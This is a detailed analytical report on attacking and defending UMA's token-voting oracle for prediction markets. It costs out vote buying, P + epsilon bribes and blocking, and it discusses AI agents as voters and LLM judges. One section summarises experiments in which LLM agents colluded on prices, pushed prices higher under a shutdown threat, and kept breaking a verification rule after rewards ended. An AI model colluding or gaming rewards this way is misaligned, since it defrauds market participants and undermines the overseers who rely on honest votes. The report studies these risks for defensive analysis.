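The higher threshold made forcing an answer 86% more expensive and blocking one 46% cheaper. Blocking costs even less when fewer honest voters take part. At 2025's average turnout of 92%, an attacker needs about 8.2 million tokens to block a result. At the year's lowest turnout, 67%, the attacker needs only about 610,000, which cost $125,000. Blocking a vote can leave a market unresolved, but it doesn't make a false bet pay.

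The price would rise as an attacker bought 36.8 million tokens, which is 40% of the circulating supply. All the UMA traded on the day of the quoted price was worth only $4.56 million. If the attacker paid an average of twice the starting price, forcing an answer would cost $15 million.

Buying from existing stakers requires fewer tokens, because each purchase also reduces the honest stake. The attacker then needs 65% of the 19.8 million tokens already staked, or 12.9 million, worth $2.6 million. But sellers must wait seven days to withdraw, so the attacker would have to start well before the vote.

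Honest holders can also stake more to defend a result, and for every token they add, the attacker needs another 1.86 tokens. But they may not see the attack in time. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that holders can stake until the commit phase ends, so an attacker could wait until the last minutes to stake.

### Why trading volume overstates the prize

According to UMA's older documentation, the oracle is secure only if corrupting it costs more than an attacker could gain by doing so. Each contract that used the oracle was supposed to report the most an attacker could gain from that contract. UMA would add these amounts together, because someone who controls the vote can falsify several answers at once. If the total came too close to the cost of an attack, UMA would raise its fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should increase the price of the rest.

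With a 51% threshold, this rule required the voting tokens to be worth more than twice the total possible profit. At 65%, it requires them to be worth about 1.54 times that profit. The 19.8 million staked tokens were worth $4.1 million in December, enough to satisfy the rule for a total possible profit of up to $2.6 million. The flat $250 fee on a Polymarket dispute does not rise with the money at stake, so it can't keep the value of the tokens in proportion to the possible profit.

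The June market on the Iran peace deal had $177 million in volume, but an attacker could never have won that much. Suppose traders put $1 million into a market, which creates a million YES tokens and a million NO tokens. If each token is traded ten times, the volume may be $10 million, but the contract still holds only $1 million. The money in open positions is an upper limit on the attacker's profit, since they profit only on tokens they own and must subtract what they paid for them.

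No figure is available for the value of open positions in the Iran market. Across all prediction markets in October 2026, open positions were worth about 14% of the month's trading volume, according to a16z crypto's figures. At the same ratio, the Iran market would have about $24 million in open positions, but this is a rough estimate because people may trade much more heavily in a disputed market.

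An attacker who bought tokens on the false side at $0.10 would gain $0.90 on each one. To recover $7.5 million, they would need 8.4 million tokens, or about a third of those in a market with $24 million in open positions. Buying that many at a low price would be difficult, because large purchases push up the price and attract attention. In most of Polymarket's markets, which are far smaller, the attack would cost more than it could earn, but the cost of controlling UMA's vote does not comfortably exceed the potential gain from the largest markets or from several markets voted on together.

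### What the attacker really loses

An attacker still owns the tokens after an attack, so the cost is the fall in their value plus any slashing, rather than the purchase price. UMA's penalties add very little. A failed attempt with 36.8 million tokens would lose 0.1% of them, worth about $7,500. A successful attack would earn the attacker about $4,100 from the honest voters, because the contract would count their votes as wrong.

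Nearly all the deterrence therefore depends on what happens to the token's price. If the price falls by a fraction f, an attacker with A tokens bought at price p loses f·A·p. UMA has always assumed that a corrupted vote would make the token worthless (f = 1), but admits that this is "probably not entirely true", since attackers could still sell their tokens for something. The seven-day withdrawal delay gives the market time to react before attackers can sell.

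If the price fell by 30%, forcing an answer would cost $2.3 million instead of $7.5 million. In an ambiguous market, the price might hardly fall. Many traders thought UMA had decided wrongly about Zelensky's suit, but others thought it was right, so holders had no clear signal to sell. The condition protects best against obvious lies, but the largest disputes on Polymarket have mostly been about wording.

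An attacker can also pass the loss to someone else. If the attacker borrows UMA tokens, votes with them and later returns the same number, the lender bears the loss when the price falls. Betting on a fall in UMA's price would have a similar effect. Someone willing to lend millions of tokens or take the other side of a large bet may be hard to find for such a small currency.

The token's price can also fall for ordinary reasons. At the $0.51 Devor reported in the Barron's investigation, the same 36.8 million tokens would have cost $18.8 million. The price has since fallen by 60%, and the cost of an attack has fallen with it, but the amounts people bet on Polymarket don't depend on the price of UMA.

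### Why large holders face a lower cost

A holder who already has B of the S staked tokens needs to buy only (t·S − B)/(1 − t) more. At a 65% threshold, each staked token they own reduces that purchase by 2.86 tokens, because they do not have to buy that token or the 1.86 tokens an outsider would need to outvote it.

The table applies this to the largest holder in the Iran vote (16.7%) and the seven largest together (50.3%), assuming they have the same shares of today's stake. The last column includes the loss on tokens they already own.

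| Attacker | Tokens still to buy | Purchase cost | Loss if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 36.8 million | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Holder with 16.7% | 27.4 million | $5.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Group with 50.3% | 8.3 million | $1.7 million | $1.9 million |
| Group with 65% | None | None | $1.3 million |

Instead of buying tokens, the group with 50.3% could persuade holders of another 14.7% to vote with it, which is realistic when the question is ambiguous. Large holders have more to lose than small ones if the token's price falls, but the group with 65% would risk only about a third as much as an outsider. Splitting a stake among a thousand wallets doesn't help the attacker, because votes are weighted by tokens.

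### The P + epsilon bribe

Bribing voters can be much cheaper than buying tokens. In 2014, Buterin considered an attacker with 1% of the votes who offered a tiny reward for supporting a false value. He thought this would fail in practice because voters would still expect one another to choose the truth. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a stronger version, devised by Andrew Miller, that works whatever voters expect.

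Suppose a voter who matches the majority earns P and one who doesn't earns nothing. The Paris station stayed dry, so NO is true. An attacker promises to pay anyone who votes YES slightly more than P, written P + ε, but only if NO wins. The voter's payoffs are now:

| Your vote | Most others vote NO | Most others vote YES |
|---|---|---|
| NO | P | 0 |
| YES, without the bribe | 0 | P |
| YES, with the bribe | P + ε | P |

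With the bribe, YES pays more than NO in both columns. Suppose P is $10 and ε is $1. If the truth wins, a voter gets $11 for YES and $10 for NO. If the lie wins, a voter gets $10 for YES and nothing for NO. Everyone who cares only about these payments therefore votes YES, so YES wins and the attacker owes nothing.

The voters have to believe the attacker would pay if the attack failed. A smart contract can guarantee payment by holding the money in advance and releasing it according to the recorded votes. The attacker needs enough capital to cover the promised bribes, but recovers all of it if the attack succeeds.

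This deposit would be tiny because UMA's penalties are small. The attacker pays only if NO passes, which can happen only if no more than 35% of the stake takes the bribe. Each bribed voter would then lose 0.1% of their stake and miss a share of the penalties worth up to another 0.054%. Compensating all of them would take about 10,700 UMA ($2,200) plus the small bonus ε, which is less than 1/3,000 of what it would cost to buy the vote.

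### Who would take the bribe

The payoff table leaves out the fall in the token's value, which affects small and large holders very differently. Someone with 10,000 tokens would lose about $1,000 if the price halved. But if their vote raised the chance of a false result by only one in 100,000, their expected loss from taking the bribe would be one cent. Their vote has almost no effect on the price, so even a small ε is worth taking.

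A holder with 16.7% of the stake has tokens worth about $680,000. If their vote raised the chance of a false result by one percentage point, and such a result would halve the token's price, their expected loss would be $3,400, so they would need a bonus larger than that. In the Iran vote, a briber would have needed at least some of the seven largest holders to reach 65%. Concentrated holdings therefore give some protection against this kind of bribe, although they also make collusion easier.

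Some voters will also refuse on principle. Buterin points out that an attacker could, in theory, offer Bitcoin miners a similar bribe to support a false version of the ledger. Bitcoin has survived, possibly because enough miners are honest to make an attacker doubt that the bribe would work. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 involved bets, persuasion and announced votes, but no known bribe of this kind.

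### Larger penalties and counter-bribes

One defence is to make a losing vote more expensive. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc, who designed an earlier system of this type, with a rule that takes more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. When the vote is nearly 50–50, the losers forfeit their entire deposits. The briber would then have to promise voters more than their deposits, which takes about as much capital as buying a majority.

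The same rule would severely punish honest voters on questions where honest people disagree. UMA is also under pressure to lower its penalties. In the discussion of Lee's proposal, a voter complained that the penalty for missing a vote was already too high, and Lee was open to a separate proposal to reduce it. A lower penalty might keep more people staking, but it would make their votes cheaper to bribe.

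People who hold the true side of the market could offer a counter-bribe. In the example above, they could promise NO voters an extra 2ε if NO wins and P + ε if YES wins. Voting NO would then pay more than voting YES whichever side wins. Unlike the original bribe, this promise costs money when it succeeds, because the defenders owe every NO voter 2ε. The attacker can also respond by raising the offer.

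The defenders have as much to lose in the market as the other side has to gain, so they could afford to compete, but each would prefer someone else to pay. Buterin makes a related point about Bitcoin. If an attacker spreads the damage over many victims, none of them has a strong reason to organise a defence.

Voters could instead try to take the briber's money without letting the lie win. If 51% voted for the truth and 49% for the lie, the attacker would have to pay the 49%. Under UMA's rule, 65% would have to vote for the truth. Buterin explains that such a plan would probably collapse because each voter does better by moving to the side that collects the bribe, and if enough of them move, the lie wins and nobody collects the bribe.

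### What sealed votes hide

Morgan (2025), in *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, reports UMA's argument that sealed votes make bribery impossible to verify because nobody can see how the vote is going. This is true only during the commit phase, since voters must then reveal their votes to have them counted. The P + epsilon bribe pays only after the result, when a smart contract can check who voted YES.

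Hiding individual votes permanently would be difficult in a system that fines the losers. If a wallet loses 0.1% of its stake after a vote between YES and NO, anyone can tell that it either chose the losing side or didn't vote.

Voters can also prove their choice before the votes are opened. A sealed vote is a hash, a code that a computer calculates from the vote and a secret random number. Anyone who has both can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code on the blockchain. Lesaege and colleagues argue that jurors who announce their votes will have trouble convincing others, but a juror can convince them by handing over the secret number. UMA's voters can replace a sealed vote until the commit phase ends, so this proof becomes final only when it is too late to influence anyone else's vote.

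A binding promise avoids this problem. A holder could put $50,000 into a smart contract that returns the money only if their opened vote is YES. Others could then rely on the announcement before they vote.

An announcement may sway a vote without any proof. Buterin warned in 2014 that someone with 49% of the votes could declare support for a false value, and others would follow for fear of ending up in the minority. He was unsure how small a share would be enough. The Discord announcement in the Trump and Xi market came from a voter with roughly 10%, whose side lost after Polymarket's statement, so the case doesn't show that 10% is enough. But the earlier rise in the price of YES suggests that an announcement can change people's expectations, which determine how a voter earns the reward.

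Sealing still has some value, because it leaves room for doubt about whether people will vote as they announced.

### How appeals raise the cost

In Kleros, a briber has to win over a larger jury after every appeal. A majority is two of three jurors in the first round, then four of seven, eight of 15, 16 of 31 and 32 of 63. Controlling all five rounds would take 62 bribed votes, compared with two for the first round alone.

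Appeals also change what a juror expects to earn from lying. Kleros pays jurors according to the final result, so an early majority may lose its deposits. Suppose three jurors each deposit $20 for the chance to earn a $10 fee, and two of them vote for a lie that a later jury overturns. The honest juror receives all three fees and the two lost deposits, for a total of $70. A juror who expected the lie to be overturned would give up that $70 and lose a $20 deposit by joining the liars, so the bribe would have to exceed $90.

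Someone has to pay for each appeal, and the fees rise as the juries get larger. Kleros lets outsiders pay these fees in return for a share of the losing side's money, so a victim with a strong case doesn't need to be rich to appeal. But few outsiders would fund a case that could reasonably go either way.

The defence depends on what people expect to happen in the last round. Buterin analysed a similar design in which each round of voting decides who earns the previous round's rewards. If voters believe an attacker will control some later round, they have a reason to side with the attacker now. In Kleros, an attacker who owns most of the tokens could win the final appeal.

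A UMA vote can't be appealed to a larger jury, since all UMA stakers can already vote. UMA has an emergency procedure that can bypass the vote, but its documentation describes this as a way to recover from technical failures, such as a breakdown of the commit-reveal system. Polymarket can set the result itself in its V2 markets, which is a more direct remedy but requires trusting Polymarket.

### Splitting the token

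A split, like the one Augur uses as a last resort, makes an attacker lose a larger share of the value of their tokens, but it doesn't increase the number of tokens they need.

In Buterin's 2015 design, anyone can raise an alarm within an hour of a vote by depositing 50 times the normal reward P. The system then splits into two versions, one for each answer, with separate tokens. If users abandon the false version, someone who voted against a false majority and raised the alarm gains 55P, compared with P for joining the majority. Someone who raised a false alarm loses 60P. Voters therefore expect others to expose a lie, and telling the truth becomes the only stable outcome.

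As with Augur, this depends on users recognising the truth. Software that can't determine the truth could follow the token with the higher price. An attacker might push up the price of the false token for a while, but would have to keep buying from everyone who wanted to sell it.

Lesaege and colleagues worry that honest disagreements could also split the community. They propose that each Kleros token holder state how much support a breakaway version would need before they joined it. A holder could require little support to escape an obvious attack and much more in a close case. At the time of their paper, Kleros had no formal mechanism for this, but its users could always copy the system and start again without the attacker.

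Even a successful split may come too late for the people in the disputed market. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* points out that the attacker still decides disputes in contracts made before the split, so an attack can be profitable if those contracts are valuable enough compared with the token. Polymarket faces the same problem because its markets hold USDC. UMA could split its token into a YES version and a NO version, but it can't duplicate the USDC in the Paris market. The market's contract would have to wait and choose one version.

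If the prediction market chose correctly after a split, the attacker would lose both the bet and the value of the tokens. If the market had already paid out on the false result, an outside attacker would lose at most what they spent on UMA, about $7.5 million at December's price.

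## What changes when many voters are machines

Someone who wants UMA's voters to approve a false answer normally has to buy tokens or bribe token holders. If AI agents cast most of the votes, a false answer could win without an attacker. Agents may vote alike because one person owns them, because they run on similar models and make the same mistakes, or because they have agreed to. Nobody has publicly identified an AI agent among UMA's voters, so the evidence on how they would behave comes mostly from laboratory tests.

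### One owner with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person opens many accounts and poses as many people. This gives the attacker no extra votes at UMA, which counts tokens rather than wallets. Each extra wallet also needs its own transactions to submit and reveal a vote.

Extra wallets can still hide how much one person controls. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. Researchers could see this only because the large holders kept their tokens in a few wallets. The largest holder in the Iran vote, with 16.7%, could have kept the same power but appeared on the ledger as a hundred small voters by splitting the tokens among a hundred wallets with about 0.17% each.

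Conversely, many owners sometimes leave the decision to one group. According to the essay *Strange Judges*, the startup UMA.rocks lets token holders pool their tokens, has a committee decide how to vote, and accounts for about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. If such a committee relied on one language model, the model's errors would affect the votes cast with thousands of separately owned tokens.

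A simple script can split tokens between wallets, but an AI agent could also make each wallet look like a different person by varying when it votes and posting different arguments under different names on UMA's Discord server. Traders already accuse one another of doing this by hand. Since voters earn rewards for predicting the majority, making an outcome falsely appear popular can lead others to vote for it. Separate wallets would also make conflicts of interest harder to discover, because investigators find them by linking voters to trading accounts.

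At Kleros, splitting a stake across wallets doesn't win extra jury seats on average. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain, explains that the chance of selection is proportional to the stake. Splitting does help if a court lets each wallet fill only one seat. Someone with 30% of the stake could then never control a jury of three from a single wallet, but would win at least two seats about 22% of the time by spreading the stake over many wallets.

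Extra accounts are most powerful when each person gets one vote. If 1,000 honest people voted and an answer needed 65% of the votes to win, an attacker would need 1,858 fake accounts. At half a cent per answer, a language model could research and write separate answers for all 1,858 accounts for about $9. A one-person, one-vote system therefore has to check that every voter is a real and distinct person, which UMA's anonymous token vote does not need to do.

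### Why a thousand similar agents can count as fewer than two

A large vote is usually more reliable than a small one because different people make different mistakes, and these tend to cancel out. They cancel less if the voters are wrong about the same questions.

Suppose n agents are equally accurate, and let v be the variance of a single agent's errors. If the errors are independent, the average of all n votes has a variance of v/n. If every pair of agents has an error correlation of c, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. An average of m independent votes would have the same variance if

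m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here m is the effective number of voters. The correlations Kota measured between three models average 0.6, so his panel of three was equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters (3/2.2). The table shows what happens as the panel grows.

| Number of agents | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
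| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

However many agents vote, they are equivalent to at most 1/c independent voters, where c is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.6 the limit is 1.67, so a thousand agents carry less information than two independent ones.

The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the errors overlap. In one simple case, each agent is right 90% of the time. On 60% of questions all the agents give the same answer, as if one agent had voted for everyone, and on the other 40% they err independently. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.6. A majority of a thousand agents is almost never wrong on the independent questions, but all thousand are wrong on a tenth of the shared ones, or 6% of all questions. A unanimous vote is therefore right about 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

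### How often different models fail together

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Oracle voters make a similar judgment when they decide whether the evidence satisfies a market's rules.

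The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

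On two other sets of questions, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48, and the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have had.

Kohli gives effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, so people also share errors, but less than models do. The comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A model that disagreed with that majority for a good reason would still count as wrong.

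The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

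*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest data set covers 349 models, found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Better models will make fewer mistakes in an oracle vote, but this finding suggests that they may share more of the mistakes that remain.

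Not all of these figures apply directly to UMA. If a dispute has only two plausible answers, two voters who are both wrong must agree, so it matters more whether models fail on the same questions than whether they choose the same wrong answer. Kohli and Kota measured these shared failures directly.

Models' confidence does not reliably reveal their shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the models from the two companies tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

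*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that widespread use of one algorithm need not be a disaster. If every drug company used the same model to rank compounds, they would still choose different ones, because only one company can patent each compound. A shared system is also easier to improve, for example by combining several models within it. This could apply to an oracle, where correcting one widely used model would correct many votes at once. The patent argument does not apply to UMA, because UMA pays voters to give the same answer.

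### How the reward punishes a correct minority

UMA rewards voters for matching the majority, which works when the truth is the most obvious answer. If voters share the same errors, a false answer can seem more obvious to them than the true one.

Suppose the Paris market's rules require one millimetre of rain, and agents running on the same model hold 70% of the staked tokens. If the model misreads the rules and treats 0.8 millimetres as enough, YES passes the 65% threshold. A person with 10,000 tokens who correctly voted NO loses 10, and an agent with the same stake gains about 4.3.

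If the model makes such a mistake in five disputes out of a hundred, the careful voter loses 50 tokens and the agent gains about 21, a difference worth only about $15 at December's price. At 13 minutes per dispute, the careful voter would also spend almost 22 hours reading. Both the reward and the saved time encourage people to run the same model as everyone else, which makes its errors more likely to win the vote.

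Kota similarly found that when three models voted, two sometimes outvoted the one that had the right answer. On 80 election questions, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time, but the weighted vote of all three was right only 91.3% of the time. The models had no stake, but under UMA's rules a correct model that was outvoted would have paid the penalty.

Unclear evidence can also give voters, even human ones, a reason to misreport what they believe. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines systems that pay people according to how well their answers match other people's. Some of these systems reward honesty if each person simply sees a yes or a no, but if people have degrees of belief, those close to the dividing line may do better by misreporting. For example, a voter who thinks a few photographs just barely prove that enough rain fell in Paris might vote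 NO because others will probably demand stronger proof. If a few such voters switch, the dividing line can move, giving others a reason to switch too.

### Do models find the same Schelling point?

Language models match copies of themselves more often than people match each other. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching another player earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When giving different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies.

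The second result is more worrying for an oracle because it suggests that agents may fail to produce independent opinions even when someone pays them to. Telling the models whether they faced an identical copy or another person made little difference.

The answer that stands out to people may not stand out to models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on two sets of 14 questions that researchers had earlier used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people often relied on shared culture. More reasoning did not help, and one model sometimes reasoned at length and then chose the first option, even though the order was random.

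Unlike these games, an oracle question comes with rules and evidence. If the evidence clearly points to one answer, a model's skill at finding a Schelling point should help it choose that answer. The risk is greater in disputes such as the one over Zelensky's suit, where models might agree on a reading that few people share.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that larger groups of copies were more likely to share information they had been instructed not to share, even though nobody had told them where to meet. Groups that mixed two models did this less, because each model tended to look for its own kind of meeting place. This supports using a variety of models, but the agents were taking a quiz and had no money at stake.

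Agents are worse at reaching agreement through discussion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents exchange messages until they settled on a number. Many groups failed even when every agent was honest and had no preferred number, and larger groups failed more often. Most of these failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. A sealed vote requires no discussion, so this difficulty offers little protection against agents making the same mistake. The finding does suggest that a large group of agents might struggle to negotiate a secret deal.

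### Experiments on deliberate collusion

Most research on collusion between agents concerns prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. Each agent saw its own sales and profits but did not know how demand worked. Some agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit ("patient") and others to care only about the near future ("short-sighted"). The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

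| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion broke down when the agents had different goals or data, and almost disappeared with five sellers. A difference in model size did not prevent collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

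Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a 30-round auction with five buyers, five sellers and a competitive price of $90. When sellers could message each other, they tried to coordinate more often and the average price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, though this increase could be due to chance, since there were only ten sessions of each kind. Pressure had a much clearer effect, raising the average price to $96.26 when a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down agents with low profit margins. Warning sellers that their messages were monitored reduced the price to $86.24 without this threat, but made almost no difference with it.

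*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents checked each other's work and voted to accept or reject it. The rules let an agent accept only if it had seen the other's complete records, but the records were too long to send. Since the work was usually correct and a correct verdict earned a reward, the agents could earn more by ignoring this rule. In an earlier study with the same setup, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that both agents broke the rule at some point in 94% of runs.

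Cahyono then tried to stop pairs of agents that had started accepting work without the records. When he told them that the rewards had ended, pairs running on three different models still accepted such work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. A fine with no explanation had no significant effect. Replacing one agent stopped the pair from breaking the rule together as long as there was no reward, but the remaining agent often continued to break it. Erasing both agents' memories stopped the behaviour completely.

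The agents ignored a rule that none of them could follow, so "collusion" is a harsh word for what they did. Once they could send complete records, they rejected nearly all faulty work. The result still matters for an oracle, because voting agents that remember past disputes could continue a bad practice after the reason for it is gone.

### How a vote differs from a price cartel

In a price cartel, each seller can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, which helps explain why collusion became harder with more sellers. In a staked vote, by contrast, each voter does better by voting YES once they expect YES to win, so a colluding group gets stronger as it adds members.

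Such a group would be harder to start, however, because it needs 65% of the stake and most voters begin by expecting the truth to win. Its members would also need a reason to lie, and the penalties that honest voters pay are tiny, so the profit would have to come from a bribe or from bets on the false answer. Agents whose owners had bet on different sides would have little reason to cooperate.

Penalties also work differently in the two settings. Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that a warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them, while making agents expect to pay damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a new seller that set prices at random worked best. These are early results from one model. Garra could impose damages because he knew the competitive price. UMA can only fine the voters who lose, so if colluding agents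 win the vote, the honest voters pay the fine. Adding one honest voter can't undo the result.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies run by AI agents, has the same weakness. It uses several agents to verify a piece of work and takes money from those it catches cheating. If two of three agents must agree, two colluding agents decide the result even when the third spots the fraud. *AgentCity* assumes, without measuring it, that an honest agent detects this kind of fraud half the time.

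Reading agents' stated reasons would not reliably expose a deal. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which the agent whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey also notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated markets and few studies have observed agents trading together in live ones.

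### How agents could strengthen the vote

Agents could also make UMA's vote more reliable by doing work that people neglect. At half a cent per report, a model could check the roughly 950,000 markets Polymarket appears to create in a year for less than $5,000. A person could then review the reports it flagged.

The clearest benefit would be higher turnout. Missing a vote costs someone with 10,000 staked tokens about $2, while having a model read the dispute costs a small fraction of that. Blocking a true answer would take about 610,000 tokens at 67% turnout, the lowest of any vote in 2025, and 10.7 million at full turnout.

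Using agents only for the missing votes would be fairly safe. If agents cast the other 33% in that vote and all chose the same wrong answer, the remaining 67% could still pass the right one by voting together. The danger is that people who now read the disputes themselves would also let a model vote for them.

Many disputes could suit an agent. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) counted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026, and in 1,792 of them (54%) voters decided the report had come too early. That share is close to the half implied by *UMIP-188*'s figures and well below the more than 80% of disputes that UMA attributed to timing. Some of these cases require little more than comparing the time of a report with the end of an event. But language models have often made mistakes about timing, so an agent would have to demonstrate its accuracy on this kind of dispute.

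Wen and colleagues suggest using models alongside human voters because a model can give a consistent written explanation that people can check. If the explanation appeared before the vote, it might have the same effect as a large holder announcing its vote. Publishing it after the sealed votes are in would avoid this.

UMA penalizes a missed vote as much as a losing one, so an uncertain agent does better by guessing than by abstaining. An agent's owner could review difficult disputes personally, and UMA could penalize an open abstention less than a losing vote. But a smaller penalty for abstaining might lower turnout, which would make results easier to block.

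Live oracles have so far tested only parts of voting by AI agents, through UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot, Olas' agents on Omen and the test cases in Kleros' court for AI agents. None of these tests shows whether agents would raise turnout at UMA, or how often they would make the same mistake as each other in a real vote.

UMA could measure this without giving agents any tokens. Ten agents on different models could submit sealed answers to every dispute before the human vote ended. At half a cent per answer, covering the 354 Polymarket votes that Devor counted in March 2026 would have cost about $18. Independent experts would then have to judge the close cases, since comparing the agents only with UMA's results would treat the human voters' mistakes as correct answers.

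## Using a fixed language model as the first reporter

Some developers want a language model to report each market's outcome first, with its version and prompt fixed once trading begins. In one form of this proposal, token holders could overturn the model's answer only by a very large majority. The aim is to protect markets from dishonest proposers and from people who control many votes.

### Choosing the judge before anyone bets

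The political economist Andrew Hall explains the basic idea in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A market's creator chooses an exact version of a model, writes its prompt, and records both on the blockchain, where traders can inspect them before betting. After the event, the model receives the prompt, consults the specified sources and gives the answer that decides who gets paid.

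One of Hall's examples is a market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, with more than $6 million in trading. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The market could follow official information or a consensus of credible reporting, and the two disagreed. If a fixed model had been the judge, traders could have tested beforehand how it would handle a disputed count, which they can't do with UMA's voters.

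A fixed model would not have helped in another of his examples, a market on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the rules relied on a government website that didn't show the change until the 13th. A model following those rules would have given the later date too.

Gensyn adds a vote to this design. Anyone can dispute the model's answer, which stands unless a share α of the votes is cast to overturn it. Gensyn recommends a threshold of 95% for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. That threshold could have prevented the false result in the Ukraine minerals market if the model had answered NO, because the wallet with about 25% of the votes would have needed another 70% of the votes to overturn the answer.

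Gensyn has a financial interest in the idea because it runs Delphi, a platform where AI models settle the markets. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that Gensyn charges 0.5% of all trading volume and plans to use the money to buy its own tokens and destroy some of them. a16z crypto, which published Hall's essay, led two of Gensyn's funding rounds.

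### Where the 95% threshold comes from

Let e be the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Gensyn assumes that an attacker controls part of the vote and that all other voters uphold right answers and overturn wrong ones. There are two cases:

- If the model is right, which has probability 1 − e, the attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn its answer.
- If the model is wrong, which has probability e, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it. This takes just over 1 − α of the votes.

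Gensyn measures the ease of each attack as one minus the share of votes it requires, which gives 1 − α in the first case and α in the second. It multiplies each by the probability of that case and calls the larger result the vulnerability:

max{(1 − e)(1 − α), e·α}

A higher threshold reduces the first term and increases the second, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal. This happens at α = 1 − e, where both terms equal e(1 − e). The table shows the terms for a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

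| Threshold | Model right: (1 − e)(1 − α) | Model wrong: e·α | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 65% | 33.25% | 3.25% | 33.25% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

This calculation requires credible neutrality, so the error rate e must not depend on what people have bet. If bettors can influence the reporter, e could be anything from 0 to 1. The vulnerability is 1 − α for a reporter who is always right and α for one who is always wrong. The larger of these is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only at a threshold of 50%. Gensyn concludes that UMA can't do better than 1/2, because its proposers can see the bets before they report.

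The comparison with UMA is inaccurate in two ways. Gensyn gives UMA's threshold as 50%, but UMA raised it to 65% in 2025. Blocking a vote also has different effects in the two systems. At UMA, it can leave a market unresolved but doesn't make the first report final. Under Gensyn's design, the model's answer stands if the vote fails, so an attacker who has bet on a wrong answer can profit by blocking the correction.

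### What the vulnerability figure hides

The 4.75% combines a probability with the share of votes an attacker needs, so it is not the chance of a false result. It also barely reflects the value of correcting the model's mistakes. At a threshold of 100%, any single voter could block a correction, which would make the vote nearly useless, yet the vulnerability would be only 5%, hardly worse than at the recommended threshold.

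The next table shows the chance that an attacker with a given share of the votes gets a false result, which is easier to interpret. It keeps Gensyn's assumption that everyone else votes correctly and again uses a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Attacker's share of votes | 50% threshold | 65% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
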